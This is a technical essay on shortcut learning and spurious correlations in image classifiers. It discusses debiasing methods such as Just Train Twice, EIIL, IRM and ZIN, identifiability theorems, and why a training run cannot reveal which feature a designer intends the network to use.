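When both features are staircases, the network can make progress on both from the first step. Suppose the spurious staircase has degree 9, the core staircase has degree 13, and $\lambda = 0.9$. Each product in the core staircase has a correlation of 0.226 with the label. Each product in the spurious staircase has a correlation of 0.273 with the spurious feature, but only $(2\lambda - 1) \times 0.273 = 0.219$ with the label. The spurious feature therefore gets no head start from being simpler. A network that follows these correlations will learn parts of both features together, and there may never be a point when it has learned one but not the other.

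Debiasing methods that collect early mistakes, or cluster early outputs, need such a moment. Qiu and colleagues tested two of them, Just Train Twice and SPARE. They paused the first network after every epoch, let each method pick out the samples it took to be bias-conflicting, and compared this set $A$ with the true set $B$ using the Jaccard score:

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

A perfect selection scores 1. If $A$ has the right number of samples and two-thirds of them are correct, the score is 0.5.

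In the parity data, the spurious feature was much simpler than the core one, and both methods recovered the conflicting samples well. They did much worse on two harder datasets, where the Jaccard score stayed below 0.5 at every epoch. One used staircases of degree 10 (spurious) and 14 (core), with 60,000 samples and $\lambda = 0.9$. The other was a version of Dominoes with $\lambda = 0.95$, in which the core task was to tell cats from dogs and the spurious half showed a truck or a car.

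The researchers then took the best selection from any epoch and trained a second network with extra weight on those samples. Worst-group accuracy did not improve, ending at 42% on the staircases and 53% on the Dominoes, where guessing would give 50%. The test favored the methods, because finding the best epoch requires knowing the true groups. Choosing a better stopping time would therefore not have made the methods work.

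Ranking samples by loss worked somewhat better, since conflicting samples tended to have high losses. But someone still has to decide how many of the highest-ranked samples to take, which is difficult without knowing how common conflicting samples are.

In the staircase data the spurious feature is still simpler than the core one, so the result is compatible with premise 2 of the original argument, that harmful spurious features are easier to learn. But it shows that a feature can be easier to learn without being learned visibly earlier.

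### Benchmarks with unusually simple shortcuts

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the usual benchmarks have a "crucial dataset bias" towards spurious features much simpler than the core ones. They found that reliance on the spurious feature spikes early in Waterbirds, Colored MNIST and the ordinary Dominoes, as it does in the parity data. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, add that the spurious feature in such datasets is unusually common, often appearing in 95–97% of the examples in a class.

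Such a selection could arise because researchers want a benchmark on which ordinary training visibly fails, and simple, frequent shortcuts make it fail most reliably. The chance that a network learns a spurious feature early, $P(E \mid S)$ in the Bayesian version of the argument, will then be higher on benchmarks than elsewhere. High scores for Just Train Twice or SPARE on these datasets are weak evidence that the methods work on shortcuts that are harder to spot.

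Qiu and colleagues built their harder cases to make the methods fail, so their results show that such failures are possible but not how often they occur in practice. They also found that networks pretrained on ImageNet were much less sensitive to the complexity of the spurious feature in Dominoes. Many practitioners start from such networks, so they may see milder effects.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) presents a method that looks for the spurious feature in the change that fine-tuning makes to a network's weights. The method's guarantee is vacuous unless the spurious correlation makes that feature dominate the change. The paper advises users to inspect the main directions of change and make a "domain-informed judgment" about whether to remove them.

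### A slow shortcut in Waterbirds

A network can learn a shortcut late even on Waterbirds. Lim and colleagues made the birds 40% smaller, to make the background matter more, and trained a ResNet-18 on the images from random weights. They tracked how quickly its answers came to match three sets of labels: the true labels, labels that called an image "waterbird" only if it showed a waterbird on water, and labels based on the background alone.

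Early in training, the network learned the background labeling more slowly than the true label, although it learned the second labeling faster. The kernel-based availability score, which estimates learning speed, was also consistently lower for the background than for the true label. At the end of training, however, the network's answers on test images were closer to the background labeling than to either of the others. Selecting only features learned before the true label would therefore have missed the background.

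Lim and colleagues trace this to class imbalance. More than three-quarters of the training images show landbirds, and the network began by classifying every image as a landbird. That prediction agrees with the second labeling on about 78% of the original training images, with the true label on 77%, and with the background labeling on 74%. This ranking matches the order in which the network appeared to learn the three labelings. The landbird majority therefore acted as another shortcut, one that requires no visual feature. The background predicts the label correctly on 95% of the images, and Lim and colleagues suspect that this greater reliability is why the network eventually relied on it.

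Collecting mistakes at this early stage would produce an error set of all the waterbirds. About 95% of them are on water, so they are bias-aligned. Copying the whole set would balance the two classes but leave the link between waterbirds and water as strong as before.

This failure is simple to fix, because balancing the classes requires only the ordinary labels. Imbalance can also make the learning curves misleading, since a network can seem to learn a feature early merely because the feature's values are as unbalanced as the classes.

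### Several shortcuts in one dataset

Waterbirds has one intended shortcut, but ordinary photographs can have several. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, point to the volleyball class in ImageNet, where both the background and other objects in the picture are shortcuts. They created the UrbanCars dataset to study such cases. Background and accompanying object each match the type of car in 95% of the training images, independently of each other. The proportions are therefore:

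| Background | Accompanying object | Share of training images |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | Expected | 90.25% |
| Unexpected | Expected | 4.75% |
| Expected | Unexpected | 4.75% |
| Unexpected | Unexpected | 0.25% |

The training set has 8,000 images, so only 20 have neither shortcut. The supplement to *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* notes that the two classes are the same size, which rules out the kind of imbalance that misled the network on Waterbirds.

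Worst-group accuracy usually reflects only the last row, where both cues are misleading, so it doesn't show which shortcut a network relies on. Li and colleagues therefore also measure how much accuracy drops when only the background is unexpected, and when only the object is. They tested methods designed to combat shortcuts, including Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice, and report that these methods often reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased reliance on another.

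The factor $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ may be one reason. A network that relies on the background makes large errors on few images, which slows its learning of everything else, including the second shortcut. With a background that is right 95% of the time, the gradient towards the accompanying object is 19% of what it would be without the background cue. Stopping the network from using the background therefore helps it learn both the object and the car faster. If the object is easier to learn than the car, the network may switch to the object.

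*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proves a related result about training a classifier to give the same answer after replacing possible shortcuts, for example by swapping a photograph's background. In a simplified linear model, replacing more of the shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy, but it can lower accuracy in some individual groups.

In the same model, searching for the features the classifier is most sensitive to finds shortcuts in order, starting with the most salient. Repeating the search could therefore find features that a single pass misses. But something has to confirm that each edit leaves the correct label unchanged. If the training data has no noise, one wrongly accepted edit can be enough to make the trained classifier ignore the core feature.

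### Rare shortcuts

Li and colleagues also found an unplanned shortcut in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and networks learn to associate watermarks with cartons. When the researchers put a watermark on every test image, the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Cartons are one of a thousand classes, so a shortcut found in a tiny share of the training images can change a network's predictions on images from many other classes.

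To test a rare shortcut, Mulchandani and Kim trained a network to classify faces in CelebA as male or female. In the training data, 10% of the men wore glasses and none of the women did. The network was much less accurate on test images of women with glasses than one trained on data without men in glasses.

If the two classes are equally large, guessing "male" for glasses and "female" otherwise is right for only 55% of the training images, although it is always right for those with glasses. A network can classify most of the men by their faces, whether or not they wear glasses, so early success or failure doesn't separate men with glasses from men without them. Mulchandani and Kim found that existing methods could not identify the images with glasses even when half of the men wore them. Reweighting also can't give more influence to women with glasses, because the training set contains none.

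A further experiment shows that a network learns a rare shortcut mainly from hard samples. The researchers first trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used its errors early in training to estimate how hard each image was. They then drew a line through the centre of 100 images from one class and trained a new network. The new network hardly used the line when the 100 images were the easiest ones, but relied on it heavily when they were the hardest. In the latter case, it assigned many test images from another class to the first class if they also had the line.

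Mulchandani and Kim therefore remove a small part of the training data that contains such samples. Just Train Twice instead duplicates samples that are hard to fit. If its error set on CelebA included a man with glasses whose face is hard to classify, the second training set would contain 50 copies of his image, which would strengthen the network's association between glasses and "male".

### Do late features do harm?

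These misses would not matter if spurious features that the network learns late were always harmless. Murali and colleagues found that pictures of aeroplanes and cars were harmless as spurious features when placed above easier pictures of clothing.

A short calculation shows why this should often be true. Suppose a network already uses the core feature and assigns the correct label a probability $p$ on every sample. A new spurious feature would help on the aligned samples and hurt on the conflicting ones, so the net push towards it is

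$$\lambda(1-p) - (1-\lambda)(1-p) = (2\lambda - 1)(1-p)$$

At $\lambda = 0.95$, this is 0.45 for an untrained network with $p = 0.5$ but only 0.009 for one with $p = 0.99$. Once the network classifies every sample confidently by the core feature, learning the shortcut would do little to reduce its loss.

But few networks become equally confident about every sample. In the line experiment, the network learned to use the line from the hardest images, as the calculation predicts when $p$ stays low on some samples. Mulchandani and Kim count frequency as part of ease, so by their criteria the rare line was hard to learn. On the hardest images, however, it may still have been easier to use than the object itself. Comparing the average difficulty of two features over a whole dataset can hide such differences between samples.

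Moderate confidence also leaves room for a shortcut. Qiu and colleagues write the loss of a network that adds a core contribution $\gamma_c$ and a spurious contribution $\gamma_s$ as

$$L = -\lambda \log \phi(\gamma_c + \gamma_s) - (1-\lambda)\log \phi(\gamma_c - \gamma_s)$$

where $\phi$ turns a score into a probability. Let $\lambda$ be 0.95 and $\gamma_c$ be 2, which on its own would give the correct label a probability of 88%. The loss is then lowest at $\gamma_s \approx 1.75$. Aligned samples get a score of 3.75 and conflicting ones 0.25, a probability of only 56%, so a little noise could push a conflicting sample over to the wrong answer. The formula takes no account of which feature the network learned first.

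Qiu and colleagues also found that a spurious feature can substantially slow the learning of the core feature when the two are similarly complex. On a limited dataset, this slowdown can leave the network less accurate on conflicting samples. Given this result and the slow background shortcut in Waterbirds, it is unsafe to assume in general that a feature learned late is benign. That assumption is most plausible when the core feature is easy to use on nearly every sample, which a designer would have to know about the task.

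A missed feature may also be hard to remove after training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) trained networks on data with a few examples of a spurious pattern, then continued training for another 70 epochs without those examples. On all three datasets, the networks still depended on the pattern about as much as before.

Common shortcuts should be easier to correct, because networks seem to store the core and spurious features separately. In a network trained on Waterbirds, Qiu and colleagues counted 135 neurons that were important for recognizing the bird and 72 for the background, with only 6 in both groups. Retraining the last layer can therefore reduce the influence of the background without destroying the network's ability to recognize birds.

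The result depends on the data used for retraining. On the staircase task, the average last-layer weight of the core neurons was 1.79 times that of the spurious ones before retraining. Retraining on the original, biased data raised the ratio to 2.13. Retraining on data in which the two features were uncorrelated raised it to 17, but balancing real data this way requires group labels.

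## Why a training run cannot reveal the intended task

A learning-speed criterion flags a wanted feature on some datasets and misses the shortcut on others. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that no rule can get all of these cases right if it uses only the distribution of inputs and labels. A short extension of their argument covers rules that also use how a network learns, including those that compare whole loss curves or several different networks.

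Lin and colleagues' theorem concerns invariant learning, which looks for features whose link to the label is the same in every environment. An environment is a portion of the data collected under one set of conditions, such as the X-rays from a single hospital. They count the direct causes of the label as invariant features, because the probability of a label given its direct causes stays the same when something else changes. They count all other features as spurious. In their examples the designer wants the invariant feature, so it is the core feature. The difficulty arises when the data are pooled and nobody recorded which environment each sample came from.

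### Two stories behind one dataset

Suppose that every image shows a digit, 0 or 1, in red or green, and that its label is also 0 or 1, with equal probability. Code red as 0 and green as 1, so that the colour can match the label too. The pool has these proportions:

| Digit matches label | Colour matches label | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.6375 |
| Yes | No | 0.1125 |
| No | Yes | 0.2125 |
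| No | No | 0.0375 |

The digit matches the label in 75% of the images and the colour in 85%.

In one possible account of these data, the digit causes the label, which equals the digit with probability 0.75. The colour then depends on the label, matching it with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in another of the same size, so colour and label match in 85% of the pooled examples.

In the other story, the colour causes the label, which equals the colour with probability 0.85. The digit depends on the label and matches it with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other, so the two match in 75% of the pooled data.

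In both stories, the digit and the colour are independent once the label is fixed, so each share in the table is a product. For example, both features match in $0.75 \times 0.85 = 0.6375$ of the images. The two stories produce the same pool, even though the core feature of one is the spurious feature of the other.

A network trained on the pool does best by following the colour, because only the colour is right in 21.25% of images and only the digit is right in 11.25%. Suppose the network is then tested in a new environment where the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. If the digit causes the label, the network gets 10% of the new images right, while a network that followed the digit would get 75%. If the colour causes the label, the network gets 85% right and the digit-follower 10%. Nothing in the pool indicates which feature causes the label, and collecting more of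 the same data would not help.

With a record of the environments, the question becomes easy. These are the rates at which each feature matches the label:

| | Digit causes label: environments 1 and 2 | Colour causes label: environments 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 75%, 75% | 80%, 70% |
| Colour | 80%, 90% | 85%, 85% |

The core feature is the one whose rate stays the same.

### The general theorem

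Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends the example to almost any pooled data. For any such distribution of inputs and labels, a second process can generate the same distribution but have different invariant features, at least one of which is spurious in the original process.

The proof rests on the fact that a joint distribution can be factored in any order. With one core feature $x_c$ and one spurious feature $x_s$,

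$$P(x_c, x_s, y) = P(x_s)\, P(y \mid x_s)\, P(x_c \mid y, x_s)$$

The right-hand side describes a process that draws the spurious feature, generates the label from it with some random noise, and then generates the core feature from both. This process produces data with the same distribution as the original, but the formerly spurious feature now causes the label. If there are several core features, the proof swaps the spurious feature's role with that of only one of them.

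The theorem's assumptions are weak. The label must be a function of its causes and independent noise, different feature values must always give different images, and the joint probability of the spurious features and the label must be nonzero. The theorem holds for any amount of data or computing power.

The general proof does not construct separate environments for the second process. Constructing them is easy when the new spurious feature matches the label only some of the time, since a 75% match rate can be the average of 80% in one environment and 70% in another. If the feature always matches the label, the match rate can't vary within the training data, but it can still change after training.

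### Colored MNIST and its mirror image

Lin and colleagues tested the example on real images. For the story in which the digit is core, they used a version of Colored MNIST that is common in research on invariant learning. Unlike the version in earlier sections, it has only two classes, and a quarter of the labels contradict the digit. For the story in which the colour is core, they built a dataset called MCOLOR. In both test sets, the spurious feature matches the label 10% of the time.

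They compared two invariant methods with ERM and Learning from Failure, which gives extra weight to the samples that a biased network gets wrong. One invariant method, invariant risk minimization (IRM; Arjovsky et al., 2019), receives the environment labels and looks for a representation of the images on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. The other, EIIL, has to infer the environments.

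Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, designed EIIL to work as follows:

1. Train a reference network, usually with ERM, and hold it fixed.
2. Divide the training samples into two artificial environments so that the relation between the reference network's output and the label differs as much as possible between them.
3. Train a new network on these environments with an invariant method such as IRM.

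Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference network uses only the spurious feature, the most extreme division puts the bias-aligned samples in one environment and the bias-conflicting samples in the other. EIIL therefore closely resembles Just Train Twice, which also separates the samples that a first network classifies correctly from those it misclassifies.

The table gives accuracy in per cent.

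| Method | Knows environments | Colored MNIST, training | Colored MNIST, test | MCOLOR, training | MCOLOR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the core feature alone | No | 75.2 | 72.1 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| ERM | No | 86.4 | 14.5 | 86.3 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 76.7 | 21.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | No | 72.5 | 67.2 | 74.0 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 71.4 | 66.4 | 84.9 | 84.7 |

ERM and Learning from Failure relied mainly on colour in both datasets, so they did well only when colour was the core feature. EIIL relied on the digit in both, so it did well only when the digit was core. IRM, which had the environment labels, did reasonably well on both.

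The proportions in the pool explain EIIL's result. If the reference network relies on colour, the method separates the images whose colour matches the label from those whose colour doesn't. The digit matches the label in $0.6375/0.85 = 75\%$ of the first part and $0.1125/0.15 = 75\%$ of the second, so it looks perfectly invariant. But this calculation uses only the pool, so it gives the same result in both stories. If the reference network had relied on the digit instead, colour would have looked invariant, because it would have matched the label in 85% of each part.

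Training accuracy does not reveal the intended task either. For both ERM and Learning from Failure, it differs by 0.1 points between the two datasets, so a researcher watching either method train could not have told the datasets apart by it. IRM's training accuracy does differ, by more than 13 points, but this is because the two datasets have different environment labels.

Creager and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs advance knowledge of the spurious feature or of a reference model that extracts it. They demonstrated this by varying the share of wrong labels in Colored MNIST while colour matched the label in 85% of the images. With more than 20% wrong labels, the reference network learned colour, and EIIL matched or beat IRM. With fewer than 10%, the reference network learned the digit, and EIIL failed where ordinary ERM did well. The researchers then supplied the knowledge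 of which feature was spurious by replacing the reference network with a hand-written rule based only on colour, and EIIL worked at every noise level.

On Waterbirds, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, and it worked better with reference networks that had not finished training. Creager and colleagues suspect this is because ERM concentrates on easy features, such as background colour, early in training. EIIL's reference model was chosen here by a learning-speed criterion, which had to take the place of the knowledge in the hand-written rule used on Colored MNIST.

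### Does learning speed add the missing information?

There is a good defence of learning speed against the theorem, which considers only the joint distribution of inputs and labels. How fast a network learns a feature also depends on its architecture, its initial weights and the optimizer. In the table of proportions, the digit and the colour differ only in their match rates, but most networks can extract colour from an image much more easily than the digit. Learning speed therefore distinguishes the two features in a way that the joint distribution alone does not.

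This reply is correct, but the additional information is about the network rather than the task. A training run follows entirely from the training samples, the architecture, the initial weights, the optimizer's settings and the random numbers that determine the order of the samples. The designer's intention is not on this list. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Two designers have the same training samples but want their networks to use different features, and each regards the other's feature as spurious.
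2. They train the same network with the same settings and random numbers, so their runs are identical down to the last weight.
3. A rule computed from the run gives both designers the same verdict about which feature is spurious.
4. The verdict is wrong for at least one of them.

The Dominoes images are an example that does not depend on a causal story. Murali and colleagues placed handwritten digits above pictures of clothes and wanted the network to recognise the clothes. Someone who wanted a network to recognise the digits could have used the same dataset, because the digit and the clothing in each image always indicate the same class, and the labels only divide the images into two classes. A rule that marks the easier feature as spurious would reject the digits in both cases, even though the second designer wants the network to use them.

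In Lin and colleagues' example, the stories differ on how the labels arose, so an investigator might find out which is right by asking the annotators. But with the dominoes, even a complete history of how the images were made wouldn't show which half the designer wants.

Besides learning speed, the argument covers prediction depth, kernel eigenvalues, clusters of early outputs, and any comparison of many networks with different architectures, provided that both designers would make the same comparison. If the runs or the rule involve chance, the two designers' probabilities of getting a correct verdict add up to at most 1, so no rule of this kind can be right more than half the time for both.

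A designer could also choose the architecture to suit the task, for example by using a network that can't detect colour to read digits. The two designers' runs would then differ, and it might be possible to distinguish them with a rule. But the information would come from the designer, who had to know that colour was irrelevant before training began.

### Datasets that are almost the same

Real datasets for two different tasks are rarely identical. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) states a lemma that extends the argument to nearly identical datasets. If the distributions of two datasets are within $\varepsilon$ of each other in total variation distance, meaning that the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most $\varepsilon$, then any algorithm's probability of success differs between them by at most $\varepsilon$. The chances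 of a correct verdict for the two designers then add up to at most $1 + \varepsilon$.

The distance is between whole datasets, so small differences between individual samples can add up. Exchanging the roles of digit and colour in the ten-class Colored MNIST changes only about 1% of the labels, but that is enough to make the two datasets easy to tell apart. The lemma therefore gives no useful limit here, and a rule that also examines the samples fitted late could give the right answer for both versions.

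The same-run argument therefore applies in full only if a correlation has no exceptions or its exceptions are ambiguous. The dominoes have no exceptions. Lin and colleagues' example has many, but they are ambiguous because wrong labels and misleading colours produce them in the same proportions in both stories.

### What the argument leaves open

*The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (Montañez, Hayase and colleagues, 2019) proves a general result of the same kind. It defines an algorithm's bias towards a target as its average chance of hitting that target minus the chance of hitting it by uniform random guessing. These biases sum to zero over all targets of a given size. Suppose the only possible targets are "colour is spurious" and "the digit is spurious". A rule that always outputs "colour is spurious" has a bias of $1 - 0.5 = +0.5$ towards the first and $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$ towards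 the second. An algorithm with no bias towards a target does no better on it than random guessing, so a useful rule has to do better than guessing on some tasks and worse on others.

Results like these don't imply that a rule will fail in practice. Montañez and colleagues report McDermott's objection that "no free lunch" theorems matter little for many real problems, because people tailor their algorithms to the problems they face. They reply that their own bounds concern the proportion of problems on which an algorithm succeeds, and so don't require averaging over every conceivable problem.

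McDermott's point about learning speed is strong. The same-run argument shows that for every task on which a rule succeeds, there is a possible task with the same data on which it fails. It doesn't show that anyone ever sets that second task. If nearly everyone who trains a network on coloured digits wants it to read the digits, a rule that calls colour spurious will nearly always be right. But how often people want the network to learn the easier feature depends on their purposes, which a training run does not record.

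Lin and colleagues similarly argue that the earlier methods EIIL, Learning from Failure and Just Train Twice succeed where the first network relies heavily on the spurious feature. They call this an inductive bias, an assumption that guides learning beyond what the data establish, and ask researchers to state such assumptions explicitly.

### Environment labels

Environment labels resolve the worked example because they show which correlation is stable. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) gives three conditions that are jointly sufficient for environments to identify the right set of features in its model. Leaving out a core feature must make the remaining relationship vary between environments, and adding a spurious feature must also make the relationship vary. Spurious features must also be unable to compensate exactly for a missing core feature.

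Two designers could have the same data, including the same environment labels, and want the network to learn different features. Environment labels identify the wanted feature only if we assume that its correlation with the class label is the one that stays stable across environments. A designer who wanted colour, but whose environments happened to vary the correlation between colour and class, would get the clear but wrong answer that colour is spurious. The designer therefore has to choose environments that differ in the correlations the network should ignore.

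IRM is also harder to use in practice than the example suggests. Creager and colleagues note that its guarantees hold only under restrictive assumptions, such as linear data and many environments. They also cite a comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which, with careful model selection, neither IRM nor other invariant methods consistently beat ERM on new environments.

### Auxiliary variables

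Lin and colleagues propose a weaker substitute for environment labels. Their method, ZIN, uses an auxiliary variable $Z$ recorded with each sample, such as the time or place of a photograph. It learns a function $\rho(Z)$ that divides the samples into environments where the current model's features look as unstable as possible, while the model learns to avoid unstable features.

They prove that, given some technical assumptions, this identifies the core features if $Z$ meets two conditions, and that it fails if either is violated. Write $H(Y \mid \cdot)$ for the uncertainty about the label that remains once the listed quantities are known. The conditions are

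$$H(Y \mid X_c, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_c) \quad \text{for every } \rho$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for some } \rho$$

where the second must hold for each spurious feature $X_s$. In words, $Z$ must add nothing about the label for someone who knows the core features $X_c$, but it must reveal that the link between each spurious feature and the label varies.

These conditions also show the problem with using learning speed to define $Z$. Suppose a network learns colour first, and let $Z$ record whether it classifies a sample correctly at that stage. In the worked example, both conditions hold if the digit is core. Knowing $Z$ adds nothing to what the digit tells us about the label, since the digit matches the label 75% of the time for either value of $Z$. But $Z$ and the colour together determine the label, which removes the 0.61 bits of uncertainty left by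 colour alone. If colour is core, the first condition fails, because $Z$ then adds information about the label to a core feature. Early success is therefore a valid auxiliary variable if the feature learned early is spurious but not if it is core, and the designer was trying to find out which it is.

Lin and colleagues tested several choices of $Z$ on artificial data in which the spurious correlation varied along only one of two coordinates. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 77.25% with both coordinates as $Z$, 77.21% with only the coordinate along which the correlation varied, and 16.84% with only the other. Using the inputs and labels themselves as $Z$ gave 58.85%, because some divisions of the samples then reveal the label.

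The researchers also trained networks to recognise smiles in CelebA, after making smiling correlate with gender. ZIN received attributes such as "young" and "eyeglasses", but not the gender labels. Its worst-case test accuracy was 47.62% with one attribute, 63.47% with four and 67.27% with seven. ERM reached 47.58%, and IRM reached 75.03% with the gender labels. More attributes helped ZIN, but the researchers had to judge which ones were safe to use. They advise choosing $Z$ with prior knowledge of how it relates to the label, and excluding anything that directly causes the label or results from it.

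### An assumption that is not enough

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, object that nobody can verify the conditions on $Z$ without making more assumptions. They prove a similar impossibility result for graphs, such as molecules. They then propose replacing auxiliary variables with two assumptions about the hidden environments. One is that every spurious correlation varies between some of the environments while the core correlation does not. The other is that the spurious correlation is either stronger than the core one in every environment or weaker in every environment.

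Chen and colleagues write that the assumption about relative strength resolves Lin and colleagues' counterexample, but both stories satisfy it. When the digit is core, the spurious colour is the better predictor in both environments, at 80% and 90% against 75%. When colour is core, the spurious digit is the worse predictor in both environments, at 80% and 70% against 85%. The spurious correlations also vary between environments, as the other assumption requires. Since both stories produce the same pooled data, these two assumptions can't be sufficient to identify the core feature.

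Their method performed well on four artificial datasets, including some where the spurious correlation was stronger and some where it was weaker. But no two of these datasets were identical except for swapped match rates, so the method never had to give opposite verdicts on the same proportions. Their theorem also makes an assumption about how a first network's right and wrong answers divide the samples, and any guarantee has to rely on that assumption.

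### How different the environments must be

Having environment labels is not enough if the environments are too similar. Zhou and colleagues work out how much they must differ in a linear model with Gaussian noise. The label depends on the core features in the same way everywhere, and the spurious features in environment $e$ are

$$X_s^{(e)} = \mu^{(e)}\, Y + \text{noise}$$

where $\mu^{(e)}$ contains one number for each spurious feature, the strength of its link to the label. If $\mu^{(e)}$ is the same in every environment, no amount of data identifies the core features. To measure diversity, Zhou and colleagues add up the differences between all pairs of environments in a matrix:

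$$F = \sum_{e < e'} \left(\mu^{(e)} - \mu^{(e')}\right)\left(\mu^{(e)} - \mu^{(e')}\right)^\top$$

Apart from exceptional coincidences, the core features are identifiable if the rank of $F$ equals the number of spurious features, that is, if the environments vary every spurious feature and every combination of them.

Suppose a car classifier can use two shortcuts, the background and an accompanying object, and is trained on data from two environments. If $\mu$ is $(1, 1)$ in one and $(2, 1)$ in the other, only the link to the background varies, so the rank of $F$ is 1 instead of 2 and the object looks as stable as a core feature. A third environment with $\mu = (1, 2)$ would show that the object is a shortcut too. The condition generally requires at least one more environment than there are spurious features, although Zhou and colleagues note that fewer can suffice when the spurious variation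 has a simpler structure.

The environments also need to differ enough. If they differ along every spurious direction, the number of samples needed per environment is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ measures how far apart the environments are. Doubling $\gamma$ cuts that number to a quarter, so a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones. In simulations, raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of core features correctly selected from 20% to 100%.

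The evidence from images is less clear. When Zhou and colleagues increased the diversity of the environments in Colored MNIST, worst-group accuracy rose from 61% to 84% for IRM, but it also rose from 54% to 76% for ERM, which doesn't use environment labels. So most of the improvement probably came from easier training data rather than from better identification of the core feature.

Finally, even when the core features can be identified in principle, finding them may take an unreasonable amount of time. Zhou and colleagues construct problems that an exhaustive search could solve with a moderate number of samples, but that no efficient algorithm can solve if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. These are worst cases, and the paper also describes simpler structures for which efficient methods work.

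## How much knowledge of the task the criterion contains

A training run cannot show which feature the designer wants, so anyone who uses a learning-speed criterion has to supply that information. Nam and colleagues acknowledged that the assumption behind Learning from Failure is a form of human knowledge, though one that takes little effort to supply. They later described it as yes/no knowledge, since the user only has to judge whether the bias in the dataset is easier to learn than the target.

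On this reading, the criterion is a prior belief that the easier feature in these tasks is usually the unwanted one.

Learning from Failure reduces the annotation that a user has to provide. On Waterbirds, the user's yes/no answer carries at most one bit of information. For someone who already knows the type of bird and knows that 95% of the backgrounds match it, each background label carries about 0.29 bits, so the 4,795 labels together carry about 1,370. The method is meant to recover those 1,370 bits from the training run, with only one bit from the user. But the recovered information is of little use if the user's answer is wrong. An ecologist who wants to sort the same photographs by habitat needs the background, so the method would correct for the wrong feature.

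### Too good to be true

The best argument for the prior comes from Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*. They point out that evolution took millions of years to produce good vision and that engineers have worked on the problem for decades. If a very simple rule seems to solve such a problem, it is more likely to exploit a quirk of the dataset than to be a solution everybody overlooked. They would distrust a perceptron, a single-layer network, that appeared to classify medical images successfully.

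A second reason to expect complex targets is that people mostly train large networks for tasks where they can't write down a rule. Someone who wanted to sort pictures by average colour could do it in a few lines of code. Spurious features aren't selected this way, because they are whatever features happen to correlate with the label, including simple ones.

Dagaev and colleagues turned the prior into a method that limits the size of the first network instead of its training time:

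1. Train a small network on the data. Theirs had one convolutional layer with four channels, followed by a classification layer.
2. Give each image the weight $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the small network assigns to the correct label.
3. Train a large network with these weights.

An image with $p = 0.95$ gets a weight of 0.05, a tenth of the weight of an image with $p = 0.5$.

They tested this on all 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, after adding a shortcut to 30% of the images in each class. The shortcut was either a short red or blue line in the corner or a faint mask of noise. From the weights alone, a simple classifier could tell which images had a shortcut with 91.5% accuracy for the line and 90.4% for the mask. When the weights came from a large network, accuracy was 70%, the same as always answering "no shortcut". After training with the small network's weights, the large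 network did about equally well on test images with helpful shortcuts, misleading shortcuts or no shortcut.

### Tasks with simple targets

Dagaev and colleagues limit their argument to difficult problems, and their results suggest why. Their method tended to help less on pairs of classes that are easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships. They suspect that the small network learned something about the objects themselves on these pairs, in which case the weights would have suppressed images because of features that the designer wanted.

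So the user needs to know whether the problem is difficult. Dagaev and colleagues also propose a warning sign for shortcuts, which is that a small network does nearly as well as a large one. Their own figures show how much the reliability of this sign depends on the task. The table gives percentage accuracy on test images of the same kind as the training images. In the stylized version of Tiny ImageNet, each of the 200 classes has its own texture.

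| Dataset | Added shortcut | Small network | Large network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Colour | 97.0 | 99.9 | 2.9 |
| Plain MNIST | None | 90.8 | 99.6 | 8.8 |
| Stylized Tiny ImageNet | Texture | 70.1 | 88.0 | 17.9 |
| Plain Tiny ImageNet | None | 8.5 | 41.4 | 32.9 |

No threshold on the gap gives the right answer for all four datasets, because the gap is smaller for plain MNIST than for stylized Tiny ImageNet. It is suspicious for a tiny network to score 70% on 200 kinds of object, but unremarkable for it to score 91% on ten digits. Judging the scores this way relies on knowledge of how hard each task should be.

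How hard a feature is for people to see is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a network to learn. People had trouble seeing the noise mask, yet a network with one convolutional layer learned it. A medical scan could likewise contain a genuine sign of disease that is faint to a radiologist but easy for a network to detect, and the prior would count against that sign.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) say in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that the assumption of a simple bias and a complex target holds only sometimes, and they advise practitioners to understand how complex both cues are before relying on it. They also say that Learning from Failure fails on Colored MNIST if colour is the target. That may be too strong, since the method would then weight examples nearly equally, which should leave training almost ordinary. Even so, almost ordinary training is the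 best result the method can give when its assumption is wrong.

### A base-rate example

The criterion's accuracy depends on what proportion of the features people apply it to are unwanted.

Suppose an investigator examines one strongly predictive feature in each of 1,000 datasets and flags the feature if the network learns it early. The rule flags 90% of unwanted features and 30% of wanted ones. In one collection of datasets, where networks are already known to fail on new data, 80% of the features are unwanted. In the other collection, a random sample of datasets, 10% are unwanted.

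| | Datasets known to fail | Datasets taken at random |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted features | 800 | 100 |
| Unwanted and flagged | 720 | 90 |
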